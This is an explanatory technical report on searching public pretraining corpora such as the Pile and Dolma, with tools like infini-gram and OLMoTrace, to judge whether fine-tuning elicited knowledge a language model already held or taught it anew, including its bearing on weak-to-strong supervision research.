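# Searching open pretraining corpora to check whether a language model had already seen the knowledge a task needs

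## Why search the training text of a fine-tuned model

Researchers can search a pretraining corpus to check whether a language model had already seen the knowledge a task needs before being trained on that task. This is possible only for the few models whose developers have published the training text. A researcher can then search the whole corpus for a phrase or a pair of names and count the places where they appear. Such searches are useful because developers build language models in two stages.

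In the first stage, *pretraining*, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text, the corpus, by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts each next token better. A *token* is the unit of text a model reads, either a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. The model learns facts as a by-product, without anyone marking them up in the corpus, because it predicts the word after "Dante was born in" more accurately if its parameters somehow hold the answer. In the second stage, *fine-tuning*, the developer trains this base model further on a far smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions with their answers, or has it attempt tasks and reinforces the attempts that score well.

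### One gain, two explanations

The running example in this report is the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" It is a *closed-book question* when the model gets no supporting text and has to answer from its parameters. If the base model answers Ravenna, where Dante died, and the fine-tuned model answers Florence, there are two possible explanations. One is *new learning*, in which the model learned from the fine-tuning data that Dante came from Florence. The other is *elicitation*, in which the base model had already stored the fact from its pretraining text and fine-tuning got the model to use it, as a well-chosen prompt might also have done. In that case, the fine-tuning examples may only have shown that a question of this form calls for a short, true answer and not the next line of a quiz sheet.

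Test scores do not show whether fine-tuning taught a model a capability or brought out one it already had. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy and loss (the prediction error that training reduces) can improve with more data in either case. The starting scores can also be identical, because a model that has a capability but does not show it behaves like one that lacks it. The difference matters to them partly because of safety. A latent capability may need only a little data and computing power to surface, so people with few resources could obtain it, while a capability that training must supply presents a higher and more predictable barrier.

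The influential superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly determines the format in which it uses them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces the hypothesis to Zhou and colleagues. Critics reply that on many tasks, performance keeps rising until the model has had a great deal of fine-tuning. The dispute is hard to settle because the hypothesis doesn't precisely define terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities".

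It may seem odd that elicitation could produce a large jump in score if it adds nothing. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, supply the arithmetic. In their account, training that stays close to the base model multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor that grows with the reward for that answer:

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

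Here p₀(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) is the probability after training, R(y) is the reward, and β is a constant that is larger the more tightly training holds the model to its starting point. (In fine-tuning on worked examples, the examples play the role of the reward.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model gives Ravenna 30% and Florence 10%, that the right answer, Florence, earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and that β is one third. Training then multiplies the odds of Florence over Ravenna by e³, or about 20, which moves them from 3 to 1 against to nearly 7 to 1 in favour. A test that scores only the most likely answer would record a change from wrong to right, although the base model already gave Florence a 10% chance. The formula also shows a limit of elicitation, since a moderate factor cannot make an answer likely if its starting probability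 is close to zero.

Li and Liu define elicitation as a change among behaviours that the base model could already produce within a finite budget of attempts. The budget has to be finite because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability. They call anything that extends this range capability creation, which is broader than new learning because it includes what a model gains through search or the use of tools. One obvious test is to put the question to the base model a hundred times and see whether the right answer ever appears. This would be informative for a long computer program, because a model is unlikely to produce a working one by accident, but much less so for a birthplace. A model that has stored only that Dante was a medieval Italian poet will sometimes answer Florence, along with Siena and Bologna, so the hundred attempts cannot show whether Florence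 came from a stored fact or from a short list of plausible cities.

Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much predictive information a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data. During the first pass through the data, one records the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, subtracts the finished model's average loss on fresh test examples, and adds up the differences. The sum is called the excess description length. They note that it measures prediction under one particular training procedure and does not describe what the model represents internally. A researcher can also study the gain from fine-tuning by searching the pretraining corpus to check whether it already contained the facts the task needs.

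### The weak-to-strong setting

The difference between the two explanations may be just a matter of curiosity for a quiz question, but it matters more in a line of safety research that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues began at OpenAI with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They had no such systems to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the system.

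They first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label a further set of examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned the large model, the student, on those weak labels. Finally they fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling of what it could do. The figure of interest is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

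If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only copied its teacher would get 0. On 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at roughly GPT-2's level typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, the student usually recovered only about a tenth.

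Burns and colleagues interpret these results as elicitation, meaning that the weak supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". A good argument for this view is that when the strong model is right and the weak supervisor's labels are wrong, the right answer can hardly have come from the labels. Burns and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a prompt containing five correctly labelled examples on seven of the language tasks. For the largest models, the prompt did about as well on many of these tasks, even though prompting changes no parameters. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), also described the result as eliciting most of GPT-4's capabilities.

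Awano and Suzuki (2026) still adopt this reading in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They assume in their mathematical model that pretraining has already narrowed down the region in which the strong network will find the feature it needs. This is a reasonable assumption for a proof, but whether pretraining did as much for a particular model and task is an empirical question. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider the role of pretraining under-explored.

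Burns and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks may have appeared in the pretraining text, at least indirectly, a problem they call pretraining leakage. For instance, they think it highly likely that GPT-4's corpus included simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of their datasets. Their results could be too optimistic, because superhuman abilities would not already appear in human writing in this way and might be harder to elicit.

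Leakage would mean that the student had recovered something people had already written down, which is presumably easier than drawing out an ability that no text spells out. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise image models pretrained without class labels, and the students still performed much better than their teacher. So the effect can occur without leakage, at least in vision. How much leakage contributed in the language tasks is still an open question.

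Researchers still use the weak-to-strong setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on better weak-to-strong methods, and tried to avoid the problem by choosing datasets that a model could not solve simply by memorizing pretraining data. The problem is not limited to this setting. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes that anyone who gives a language model a supposedly new task can never be sure that the model did not see it in training. Outsiders cannot check the guess about science questions because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's corpus, but they can at least search a corpus that is public.

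### What there is to count

A corpus is a collection of *documents*, such as web pages, encyclopedia articles or scientific papers. The most literal kind of search looks for an *n-gram*, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Counted in words, "Dante was born in Florence" is a 5-gram, and it contains three 3-grams: "Dante was born", "was born in" and "born in Florence". A search for the whole 5-gram finds only that exact wording, so it misses a page that instead calls Florence the birthplace of Dante.

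A looser search looks for *co-occurrence*, where two terms appear in the same document or in a shorter window of text, in any order and at any distance apart. The co-occurrence count is the number of documents or windows that contain both. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), the source of the Dante question, treats a document as relevant if it mentions both the main entity in the question and the entity that answers it, and studies how a model's accuracy depends on the number of such documents. Searching for "Dante" and "Florence" together does find the page about the birthplace, but it also finds an advertisement for a hotel on Florence's Via Dante Alighieri.

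In either case, the researcher wants to establish *exposure*, meaning that the model's training text included content that states or supports the fact. A count of strings or names is a proxy for exposure.

### From text to answer

Concluding from a match in the corpus that fine-tuning elicited a stored fact requires several inferences, and each can be wrong.

1. **The corpus contains the fact.** The match may be the hotel advertisement, in which case both names are there and the birthplace is not.
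2. **The model trained on that text.** Developers often gather more text than they use. The *data pool* is everything they collected, and the *training mix* is the part that went into the model, some of it more than once. A page about Dante may sit in the published pool although the developer left it out of the mix.
3. **The model encoded the fact.** A fact is *encoded* if tests of the model find it stored. A single sentence about Dante is a minute part of a large corpus, and the training step that used it may have left nothing for such tests to find.
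4. **The model can express the fact.** A fact is *expressed* if the model gives it when asked. The parameters may hold Florence while the model, faced with the plain question, still answers Ravenna.

A correct answer does not reliably show that a model saw the relevant fact in training. A model that always answered "Florence" would get a fair number of questions about medieval Italian poets right. Exposure and correctness therefore have to be recorded separately, which gives four possible cases. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures these cases on models with a public corpus.

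| | The model answers rightly | The model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen:** the training text states or supports the fact | Several pages give Dante's birthplace, and the model answers Florence. | The same pages are in the training text, but the model answers Ravenna. |
| **Unseen:** the training text does not state or support the fact | No page gives or implies the birthplace. The model answers Florence because that is a likely home for a medieval Italian poet. | No page gives or implies the birthplace, and the model answers Rome. |

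To study fine-tuning, a researcher fills in this table twice, once for the base model and once for the fine-tuned one. The rows stay the same because fine-tuning can change the model's answers but not the pretraining text. Suppose the answer to the Dante question goes from wrong to right. If the pretraining text stated the birthplace, fine-tuning may have elicited knowledge the model already had. If the pretraining text lacked the birthplace and a fine-tuning example supplied it, the model probably learned it during fine-tuning. If neither the pretraining text nor the fine-tuning examples contained it, the model inferred or guessed it, unless the search missed a passage.

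Sometimes the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data contain the same fact, such as that Dante was born in Florence. The base model may have already learned the fact in pretraining, or it may have been trained on the sentence without encoding the fact and learned it only from the fine-tuning example. Counting documents cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the researcher has to test whether the base model knows the fact before fine-tuning.

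## Models whose training text is public

Most developers who release a model for download do not release its training text. An *open-weight* model comes with its parameters, so researchers can run and fine-tune it but cannot search its training text. A *fully open* model also comes with its training data and code. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma 4 among the recent open-weight systems, and notes that the developers of most such systems have documented their pretraining corpora only partially or not at all.

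Secret training data is a particular problem for research on fine-tuning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, point out that the leading open work on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers starts from open-weight models whose earlier training data is secret. If that data contained the test problems, rewards unrelated to the right answer can raise the score as much as rewards based on it. Researchers who cannot search the data may then credit reinforcement learning with knowledge the model already had.

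### The main candidates

A corpus that anyone can download may still be hard to search. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), a post by one of the developers of the search engine infini-gram, explains that users can see little of what a dataset of a dozen terabytes contains on the sharing site Hugging Face, because the site's search function cannot handle it. Someone has to build an index before the dataset can be searched. The last column of the table relies mainly on the indexes listed in *API Endpoint*, the documentation for infini-gram's public search service.

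| Model family | Training text | Size | Checkpoints and data order | Search index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX | The Pile | 334 billion tokens | At least 30 checkpoints per model | Yes |
| Pythia | The Pile, or a deduplicated copy | 334 billion tokens, or 207 billion deduplicated | 154 checkpoints per model, and the exact order | Yes, for the standard Pile |
| BLOOM | ROOTS | 490 GB of English, plus other languages | At least 8 checkpoints per model | None from infini-gram, but a public list of the entities in each English document |
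| OLMo 1 | Dolma, in successive versions | 2.6 trillion tokens in version 1.7 | Intermediate checkpoints | Yes, for version 1.7 |
| OLMo 2 | OLMo-mix-1124, then a smaller mid-training mix | 4.6 trillion tokens | Checkpoints during pretraining and after each later stage | Yes, including later stages for some models |
| Olmo 3 | Dolma 3 | Pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, mix of 5.9 trillion | All intermediate checkpoints, and a reconstruction of the mix | None from infini-gram |
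| nanochat (original version) | FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion tokens, of which a run uses a small part | The researcher trains the model and can save both | None from infini-gram |
| Instella-MoE | A mixture of open corpora | 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining | One checkpoint per major stage | None from infini-gram |

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's parameters saved at some point in training. The sizes are only roughly comparable because tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, split it differently. For example, infini-gram has indexed the same sample of 13 million Dolma documents with two tokenizers, which produced 9.2 billion and 8.0 billion tokens.

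OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is probably the most convenient choice for questions of fact. Infini-gram's indexes for its 13- and 32-billion-parameter Instruct models cover the later training stages as well as pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues also report that the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scores 37.2% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, against 30.9% for the newer Olmo 3.1 Think model of the same size. The newer model would suit a study of reasoning better, since it scores 96.2% against 49.2% on a standard set of competition mathematics problems.

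Olmo 3 is harder to search. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) leaves it out of part of the study because infini-gram has no query interface for it. According to a tutorial by the cloud provider DigitalOcean, Ai2 has connected Olmo 3 to OlmoTrace, a tool that matches a model's output to passages in its training data. But OlmoTrace starts from the model's response, so if the model wrongly answers Ravenna to the Dante question, the tool will look for text that matches that answer.

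Pythia is older and weaker, but it has the best record of what the model was trained on and when. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same text in the same order. The team saved a checkpoint about every 2 billion tokens, with extra ones near the start, and published a tool that reconstructs the contents of every batch. A researcher can find the step at which Pythia was trained on a page about Dante and test the checkpoints before and after it. The range of sizes would also suit a weak-to-strong experiment, since the small teacher and the large student would have had the same pretraining text. The smallest models are a poor choice for studying recall, because Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy in these models had little relation to how often the relevant terms appear in the corpus.

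The other families serve narrower purposes. BigScience's BLOOM is much larger, at up to 176 billion parameters, but it is multilingual, so searching the English part of its training corpus, ROOTS, misses whatever it learned about Dante from other languages. Chen and colleagues also used OpenLLaMA and StarCoder. OpenLLaMA was trained on RedPajama, which infini-gram has indexed, and StarCoder was trained only on code. nanochat is Andrej Karpathy's compact code for building a small chatbot from scratch. He first set it up to train on FineWeb-Edu, web pages that Hugging Face selected for educational value. A researcher can delete every page that gives Dante's birthplace and retrain the chatbot, which would be prohibitively expensive with a 32-billion-parameter model.

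### Pool, mix and repetition

Once a researcher has chosen a model, the next problem is that the published text and the text used in training are rarely identical. Dolma 3 illustrates this well because Ettinger and colleagues released both its data pool and its training mix. The mix is about a third smaller overall, but its composition is also different:

| Source | Pool (tokens) | Mix (tokens) | Mix ÷ pool |
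|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Papers with LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

The last column is an average, and individual documents vary widely around it. The pool has 9.67 billion web documents and the mix has 3.15 billion, so the model was not trained on at least two thirds of the web pages in the pool. Even Wikipedia and Wikibooks drop from 6.67 million documents in the pool to 4.24 million in the mix.

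The developers sorted the web pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 tiers by estimated quality, and set a repetition rate for each tier. In one example, they drop the worst 40% of the pages and include the best 5% seven times, the maximum. Suppose the pool contains two pages that state Dante's birthplace, one in the top tier and one in the bottom tier. A search of the pool would find both pages, but at those rates the training data would contain seven copies of the first and none of the second.

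The developers had earlier removed copies from the web collection. Exact deduplication cut it from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and further passes brought it to 9.7 billion, so a fact that thousands of sites had copied may remain in a single document. How many times Olmo 3 was trained on that document depends on its quality score and topic, and hardly at all on how common the fact is on the web.

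Even the released mix may contain text that the model did not learn from. Ettinger and colleagues describe their released mixes as reconstructions of the data sampled in training, and they count a document as included if it contributed at least one token, so the sentence about Dante could be in a part that the model was not trained on. The documentation of a training library, MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, describes a further filter, which zeroes the loss on any training sequence where a short run of tokens recurs 32 times or more. The model learns nothing from predicting that sequence, although the text is in the mix. This should rarely affect ordinary prose, but it could affect long lists and tables.

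Pythia has a simpler version of the same problem. Biderman and colleagues stopped training after about 300 billion tokens, while the standard Pile has 334 billion, so the models may never have been trained on roughly a tenth of the corpus. They therefore urge anyone studying the effect of the data to count with their batch tool. They also trained a second set of models on a 207-billion-token copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, going through it about one and a half times. A count from the standard Pile would include near-duplicates that these models were never trained on and would miss the repetition from the extra half pass.

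### Later stages and changed versions

The base models that researchers fine-tune have now often gone through *mid-training* as well as pretraining. Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected data, meant to strengthen particular abilities. For Olmo 3 this stage used 100 billion tokens, and almost 14 billion of them came from synthetic question-and-answer collections, including one made from Wikipedia. It also included instructions with responses and worked reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues kept such material out of pretraining, partly because it tends to have an outsized effect on test results.

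For the Dante question, this means that the base model has been trained to answer questions before anyone fine-tunes it. Dante's birthplace may also appear only in the mid-training data, which a search of the pretraining mix alone would miss. A final stage, which trains Olmo 3 to handle long documents, adds 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size. Researchers who start from the Instruct or Think version also have to search the *post-training* data, which consists of the examples, preferences and reinforcement tasks used to turn the base model into an assistant.

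Mid-training also complicates the order of the data. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went through two parallel mid-training runs, and its developers merged the resulting parameters. Liu and colleagues likewise combined checkpoints from several data mixtures to build Instella-MoE. A merged model has no single sequence of mid-training text, so two passages from that stage may have no definite order.

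An index of the complete training data avoids some of these difficulties. Infini-gram's index for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct adds about 35 billion tokens of mid-training and post-training data to the pretraining mix. It leaves out mid-training sources that already appeared in pretraining, so it undercounts how often the model was trained on a passage from those sources, though it can still show that the passage was in the training data.

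Corpora also change after their release. A June 2024 entry in infini-gram's changelog lists a new index for Dolma 1.7 and the retirement of the index for Dolma 1.6. The service now lists only a sample of about 9 billion tokens from version 1.6, so anyone studying a model trained on an earlier version of Dolma must either build an index or search a later version.

The Pile has lost material for a different reason, a copyright complaint. One of its 22 sources was Books3, a large collection of pirated books, which its host took down in 2023 after the complaint. Some copies of the Pile now in circulation omit Books3, although GPT-Neo and Pythia trained on it. A quick check is to compare the number of documents in a copy's training portion with the 210,607,728 in infini-gram's index of that portion. A smaller number indicates that something is missing.

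The developers' filters are also worth checking before a search. For Olmo 3, they kept only web pages that a classifier identified as English, from crawls up to the end of 2024. Their copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so the training data could include a news site's report of an event in early 2024, but that copy of Wikipedia would not cover it.

### Proxy corpora

When no index of a model's training text exists, a researcher may search a different corpus in its place, called a *proxy corpus*. Another version of the training corpus is a close proxy, while a general collection of web pages is a distant proxy for a commercial model's secret training data. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* says only that open datasets give "some proxy" for such secret data.

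A proxy can also be misleading if it is newer than the model's training data. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, the documentation of a related search service, lists indexes of the monthly Common Crawl web archives from January to July 2025. All of these archives are later than the cutoff for Olmo 3's web data, so they are an unreliable substitute for it. A matching page from May 2025 could have appeared online after the developers had finished collecting.

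The best evidence in favour of proxies comes from Kandpal and colleagues. They counted relevant documents for questions from the TriviaQA quiz collection in several corpora and compared the results. For each pair of corpora, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether two sets of counts put the questions in the same order. If no two questions tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

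where n is the number of questions and dᵢ is the difference between question i's rank in one corpus and its rank in the other. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, and 0 that there is no overall tendency for the ranks to agree.

The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.97 for every pair among ROOTS, the Pile, C4 (filtered web pages) and OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit), and between 0.87 and 0.91 when one of the two corpora was Wikipedia. These correlations are high even though different teams assembled the collections in different ways, which suggests that a researcher can use one large English corpus to separate questions about common facts from questions about rare ones, even if the model trained on another.

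These correlations do not show that a fact missing from the proxy was also missing from the training text. Suppose five facts appear in 20,000, 3,000, 400, 50 and 2 documents of one corpus, and in 900, 110, 25, 1 and 0 documents of another. The order is the same, so ρ is exactly 1, yet the second corpus lacks the fifth fact. Kandpal and colleagues also discarded questions with no relevant documents, because they considered name-matching errors the likely cause. The correlations therefore exclude the cases that a claim of absence would depend on.

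Because corpora differ in size, a search of one is likely to miss some facts that another contains. OpenWebText has 39 GB of text and the Pile has 825 GB. If relevant documents were spread evenly through both, a fact with ten documents in the Pile would have on average about half a document in OpenWebText, and a search of OpenWebText would find nothing about 60% of the time. Two corpora can also rank rare facts differently even when their document counts are highly correlated overall. Most TriviaQA questions are about things that appear in hundreds or thousands of documents, and the counts can follow a similar order across that wide range even if the order of two obscure facts is reversed.

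OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training data, so Kandpal and colleagues used OpenWebText as a proxy and scaled up its counts to the size of GPT-3's corpus. They put the results in an appendix, with a warning about the sources of error. Scaling can correct for the difference in size on average, but a count of zero stays at zero.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) is a good example of how to label a proxy. To find where chatbots get stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", Šekrst counted them in the text from each stage of training. For Pythia, Šekrst searched the Pile, and for OLMo 2, Dolma version 1.7. Both the main text and the appendix state that Dolma 1.7 is a proxy for the real mix, and Šekrst describes the OLMo rates as "approximate in a way the Pile rates are not".

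This does not undermine the main conclusion. The phrase occurs 742 times in Dolma 1.7, or about 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the example dialogues used for fine-tuning, it occurs about 2,660 times per billion. For the two rates to match, OLMo 2's actual pretraining mix would have to contain the phrase more than 9,000 times as often as Dolma does, which is hard to believe. The same data are not enough to establish the exact rate in OLMo 2's pretraining text, or to show that some rarer phrase never occurred there.

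The paper's labelling is imperfect because its list of models gives Dolma 1.7 as OLMo 2's pretraining corpus without noting that it is a proxy. Anyone repeating the count can avoid the proxy by using the index of OLMo 2's own pretraining mix that infini-gram now lists.

### Checklist for choosing a model

- Confirm that the developer has released the training text as well as the parameters.
- Check that the model is strong enough for the task, and that the corpus covers the right language and period.
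- List every stage the starting model has been through, including mid-training, and find the data for each.
- Establish whether the index covers the pool or the mix, and whether it is the deduplicated version.
- Find out how often the developer repeated each source, and whether training stopped before the end of the corpus.
- If the timing matters, choose a model with frequent checkpoints and a published data order.
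- If only a proxy is available, name it next to every count and do not use it to claim that a fact was absent.

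## How the search tools count

Search tools use an *index*, a data structure that takes hours or days to build but then lets the tool search quickly without rereading the whole corpus for every new phrase. One kind of index gives the number of times an exact string occurs, and another gives the number of documents that contain certain words. A ranking method gives a list of promising documents but no count. All of these methods find *surface matches*, passages whose characters or tokens match the query, whatever the passages mean.

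### Suffix arrays

A *suffix* is the part of a text that runs from some word to the end. The ten-word text "Dante was born in Florence, Petrarch was born in Arezzo" has ten suffixes, one starting at each word. The table lists them in alphabetical order, ignoring the comma and the capitals.

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix | Word before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Arezzo | in |
| 2 | 8 | born in Arezzo | was |
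| 3 | 3 | born in Florence Petrarch was … | was |
| 4 | 1 | Dante was born in Florence … | (start of text) |
| 5 | 5 | Florence Petrarch was born … | in |
| 6 | 9 | in Arezzo | born |
| 7 | 4 | in Florence Petrarch was … | born |
| 8 | 6 | Petrarch was born in Arezzo | Florence |
| 9 | 7 | was born in Arezzo | Petrarch |
| 10 | 2 | was born in Florence … | Dante |

The second column, read downwards, is the *suffix array*: 10, 8, 3, 1, 5, 9, 4, 6, 7, 2. Suffixes that begin with the same words are always in neighbouring rows, so counting "born in" only requires finding the first and last rows that begin with it. *Binary search* finds them by repeatedly halving the range of rows left to search.

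The search starts in the middle, at row 5, which begins with "Florence". That comes after "born in" alphabetically, so every match must be in rows 1 to 4. Row 2 begins with "born in" and row 1 does not, so row 2 is the first match. Row 3 also begins with "born in" and row 4 does not, so row 3 is the last. The phrase therefore occurs twice, and the array gives its positions as words 8 and 3.

This saves almost no work on ten words, but doubling the length of a text adds only one halving, so a search of a trillion tokens takes about 40 halvings. At each one, the program reads an entry of the suffix array and then the text it points to, so the search takes about 80 disk reads, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*. The searches for the first and last match share most of these reads.

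### infini-gram

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four open corpora with a combined 5 trillion tokens. The index uses 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for a pointer in the suffix array. For RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens, it takes up about 10 TB, and one machine with 128 processors built it in about two days. A precomputed table of all the 5-grams in a corpus of that size would take up 28 TB and could not be used to count six-token phrases.

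Counting how often a phrase appears takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and the phrase's length hardly affects the time. On the Pile, phrases of 5 tokens and of 1,000 tokens both took 14 milliseconds.

Infini-gram counts occurrences rather than documents, so a biography that contains "Dante was born" three times adds three to the total. To count documents, a researcher has to follow the pointers back to the text, which infini-gram also supports, and count each document once.

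Queries can join several phrases with AND and OR. According to infini-gram's documentation, the engine applies OR before AND, the reverse of the usual convention. The query "Dante OR Alighieri AND Florence OR Firenze" therefore finds places where either form of the poet's name is near either form of the city's. By default, the two can be no more than 100 tokens apart, but users of the public service can raise the limit to 1,000. The result is therefore a count of co-occurrences within a window of text, which can be much lower than the count for whole documents. In the Pile's small validation set, for example, "natural language processing" and "deep learning" occur together 6 times within 100 tokens and 14 times within 1,000, according to infini-gram's *Python Package* documentation.

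Researchers can add or subtract counts of a single phrase from separate indexes, which is useful for models trained in stages. The index for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct has 82,461,386 more documents than the index for its pretraining mix, exactly the number in infini-gram's separate index for the later stages. Subtracting the pretraining count from the Instruct count therefore shows how often "Dante was born in Florence" occurs in the mid-training and post-training data, apart from the sources that the index omits.

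### infini-gram mini and the FM-index

A suffix array is larger than the text it indexes. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* estimates that storing one for all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte of text, would cost $560,000 a month. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead use the *FM-index*, a compressed index related to the suffix array and common in bioinformatics.

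A search for "was born in" needs only the last column of the table above and begins with the final word, "in". Rows 6 and 7 start with "in", and the word before it is "born" both times, so "born in" occurs twice. These occurrences are rows 2 and 3, which start with "born". The word before "born" is "was" both times, so "was born in" also occurs twice, in rows 9 and 10. The words before "was" in those rows are "Petrarch" and "Dante", so "Dante was born in" occurs once.

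The column is easy to compress because it contains the words of the text in an order that puts many identical words next to each other. A program can also reconstruct the text from the column, so the index does not have to include a separate copy. Infini-gram mini stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and computes the others when needed.

The FM-index is 44% of the size of the text. For the Pile, it takes 0.59 TB, while Infini-gram's suffix array index takes 2.5 TiB, nearly five times as much and about twice the size of the text. Xu and colleagues compare the FM-index with a suffix array six times the size of the text, but that ratio fits an array with a 5-byte pointer for every byte of text, and Infini-gram stores a pointer only for every token.

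The drawback is that long queries are slow, because the search takes a step for each byte. Counting a string of up to 10 bytes takes at most 0.4 seconds on any of the corpora, but counting a string of 1,000 bytes takes 25 seconds on DCLM-baseline, a collection of filtered web pages.

Because infini-gram mini works on bytes, it finds a string even where it begins or ends in the middle of a word, so a search for "Rome" also counts every "Romeo". Its documentation lists query types for counting a string and fetching the documents that contain it, but none for AND queries, so a researcher looking for documents that mention two names has to fetch the documents for one name and search them for the other.

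### Inverted indexes and counting passes

An *inverted index* lists the documents that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. If the toy text were two documents, the list for "Dante" would be document 1, the list for "born" documents 1 and 2, and the list for "Florence" document 1. To count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, the engine counts the entries that appear in both lists. The two names can be any distance apart within a document. An inverted index is the natural tool for counting co-occurrence in whole documents, the criterion that Kandpal and colleagues used, although they first linked the names in each document to particular people and places.

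For *What's In My Big Data?* (WIMBD), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built inverted indexes of large corpora with the search engine Elasticsearch. According to Xu and colleagues, such an index takes up about twice as much space as the text.

WIMBD's second method reads the whole corpus and needs no index. It divides the text among many processors, which each count their share, and adds up the results. The counts are exact when the full list of items to count fits in memory, as it does for documents per website. A list of all the different 10-grams in a corpus would be far too long, so WIMBD uses a hash function to convert each one to a short number and keeps a count for each number. Different 10-grams sometimes get the same number and are counted together. A larger table of counts makes this less likely.

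Elazar and colleagues used these passes for general questions about ten corpora, such as which phrases are most common and how many documents are copies. For a study of facts, a counting pass would make sense when no index of the corpus exists and the researcher already has the full list of queries, because one pass can count thousands of phrases. Any query added later needs another pass.

### BM25

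A search for all the words of a question finds few documents, and a search for any of them finds far too many. *BM25* is a standard formula for putting the second, longer list in order. The score of a document is a sum over the words of the query:

score = Σ IDF · f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b · L/Lₐ))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and Lₐ the average length in the collection. The constants k and b are often set at about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In a common version it is

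IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n the number that contain the word. Suppose that in a collection of a million documents, 200,000 contain "born" and 500 contain "Dante". The weight of "born" is then 1.6 and that of "Dante" 7.6, so a page about Dante that never uses the word "born" outranks a page about the birth of someone else. Repetition has a limited effect. In a document of average length, ten mentions of "Dante" score just under twice as much as one.

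BM25 is good for deciding which documents to read first, but it cannot count the documents that state Dante's birthplace, because no score cutoff separates them from the rest. The website of a hotel on Florence's Via Dante Alighieri could easily score higher than an encyclopedia article that mentions the birthplace once.

### OLMoTrace

All of these tools require the researcher to decide what to search for. OLMoTrace takes a model's response and searches for pieces of it in the training data. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes five steps.

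1. Find every stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer such stretch. A stretch cannot begin or end inside a word or continue past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the stretches whose tokens are least likely to occur together by chance, which favours long stretches with unusual words. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, so 23 for a typical response of 458 tokens.
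3. Fetch up to ten passages for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the whole response as the query.

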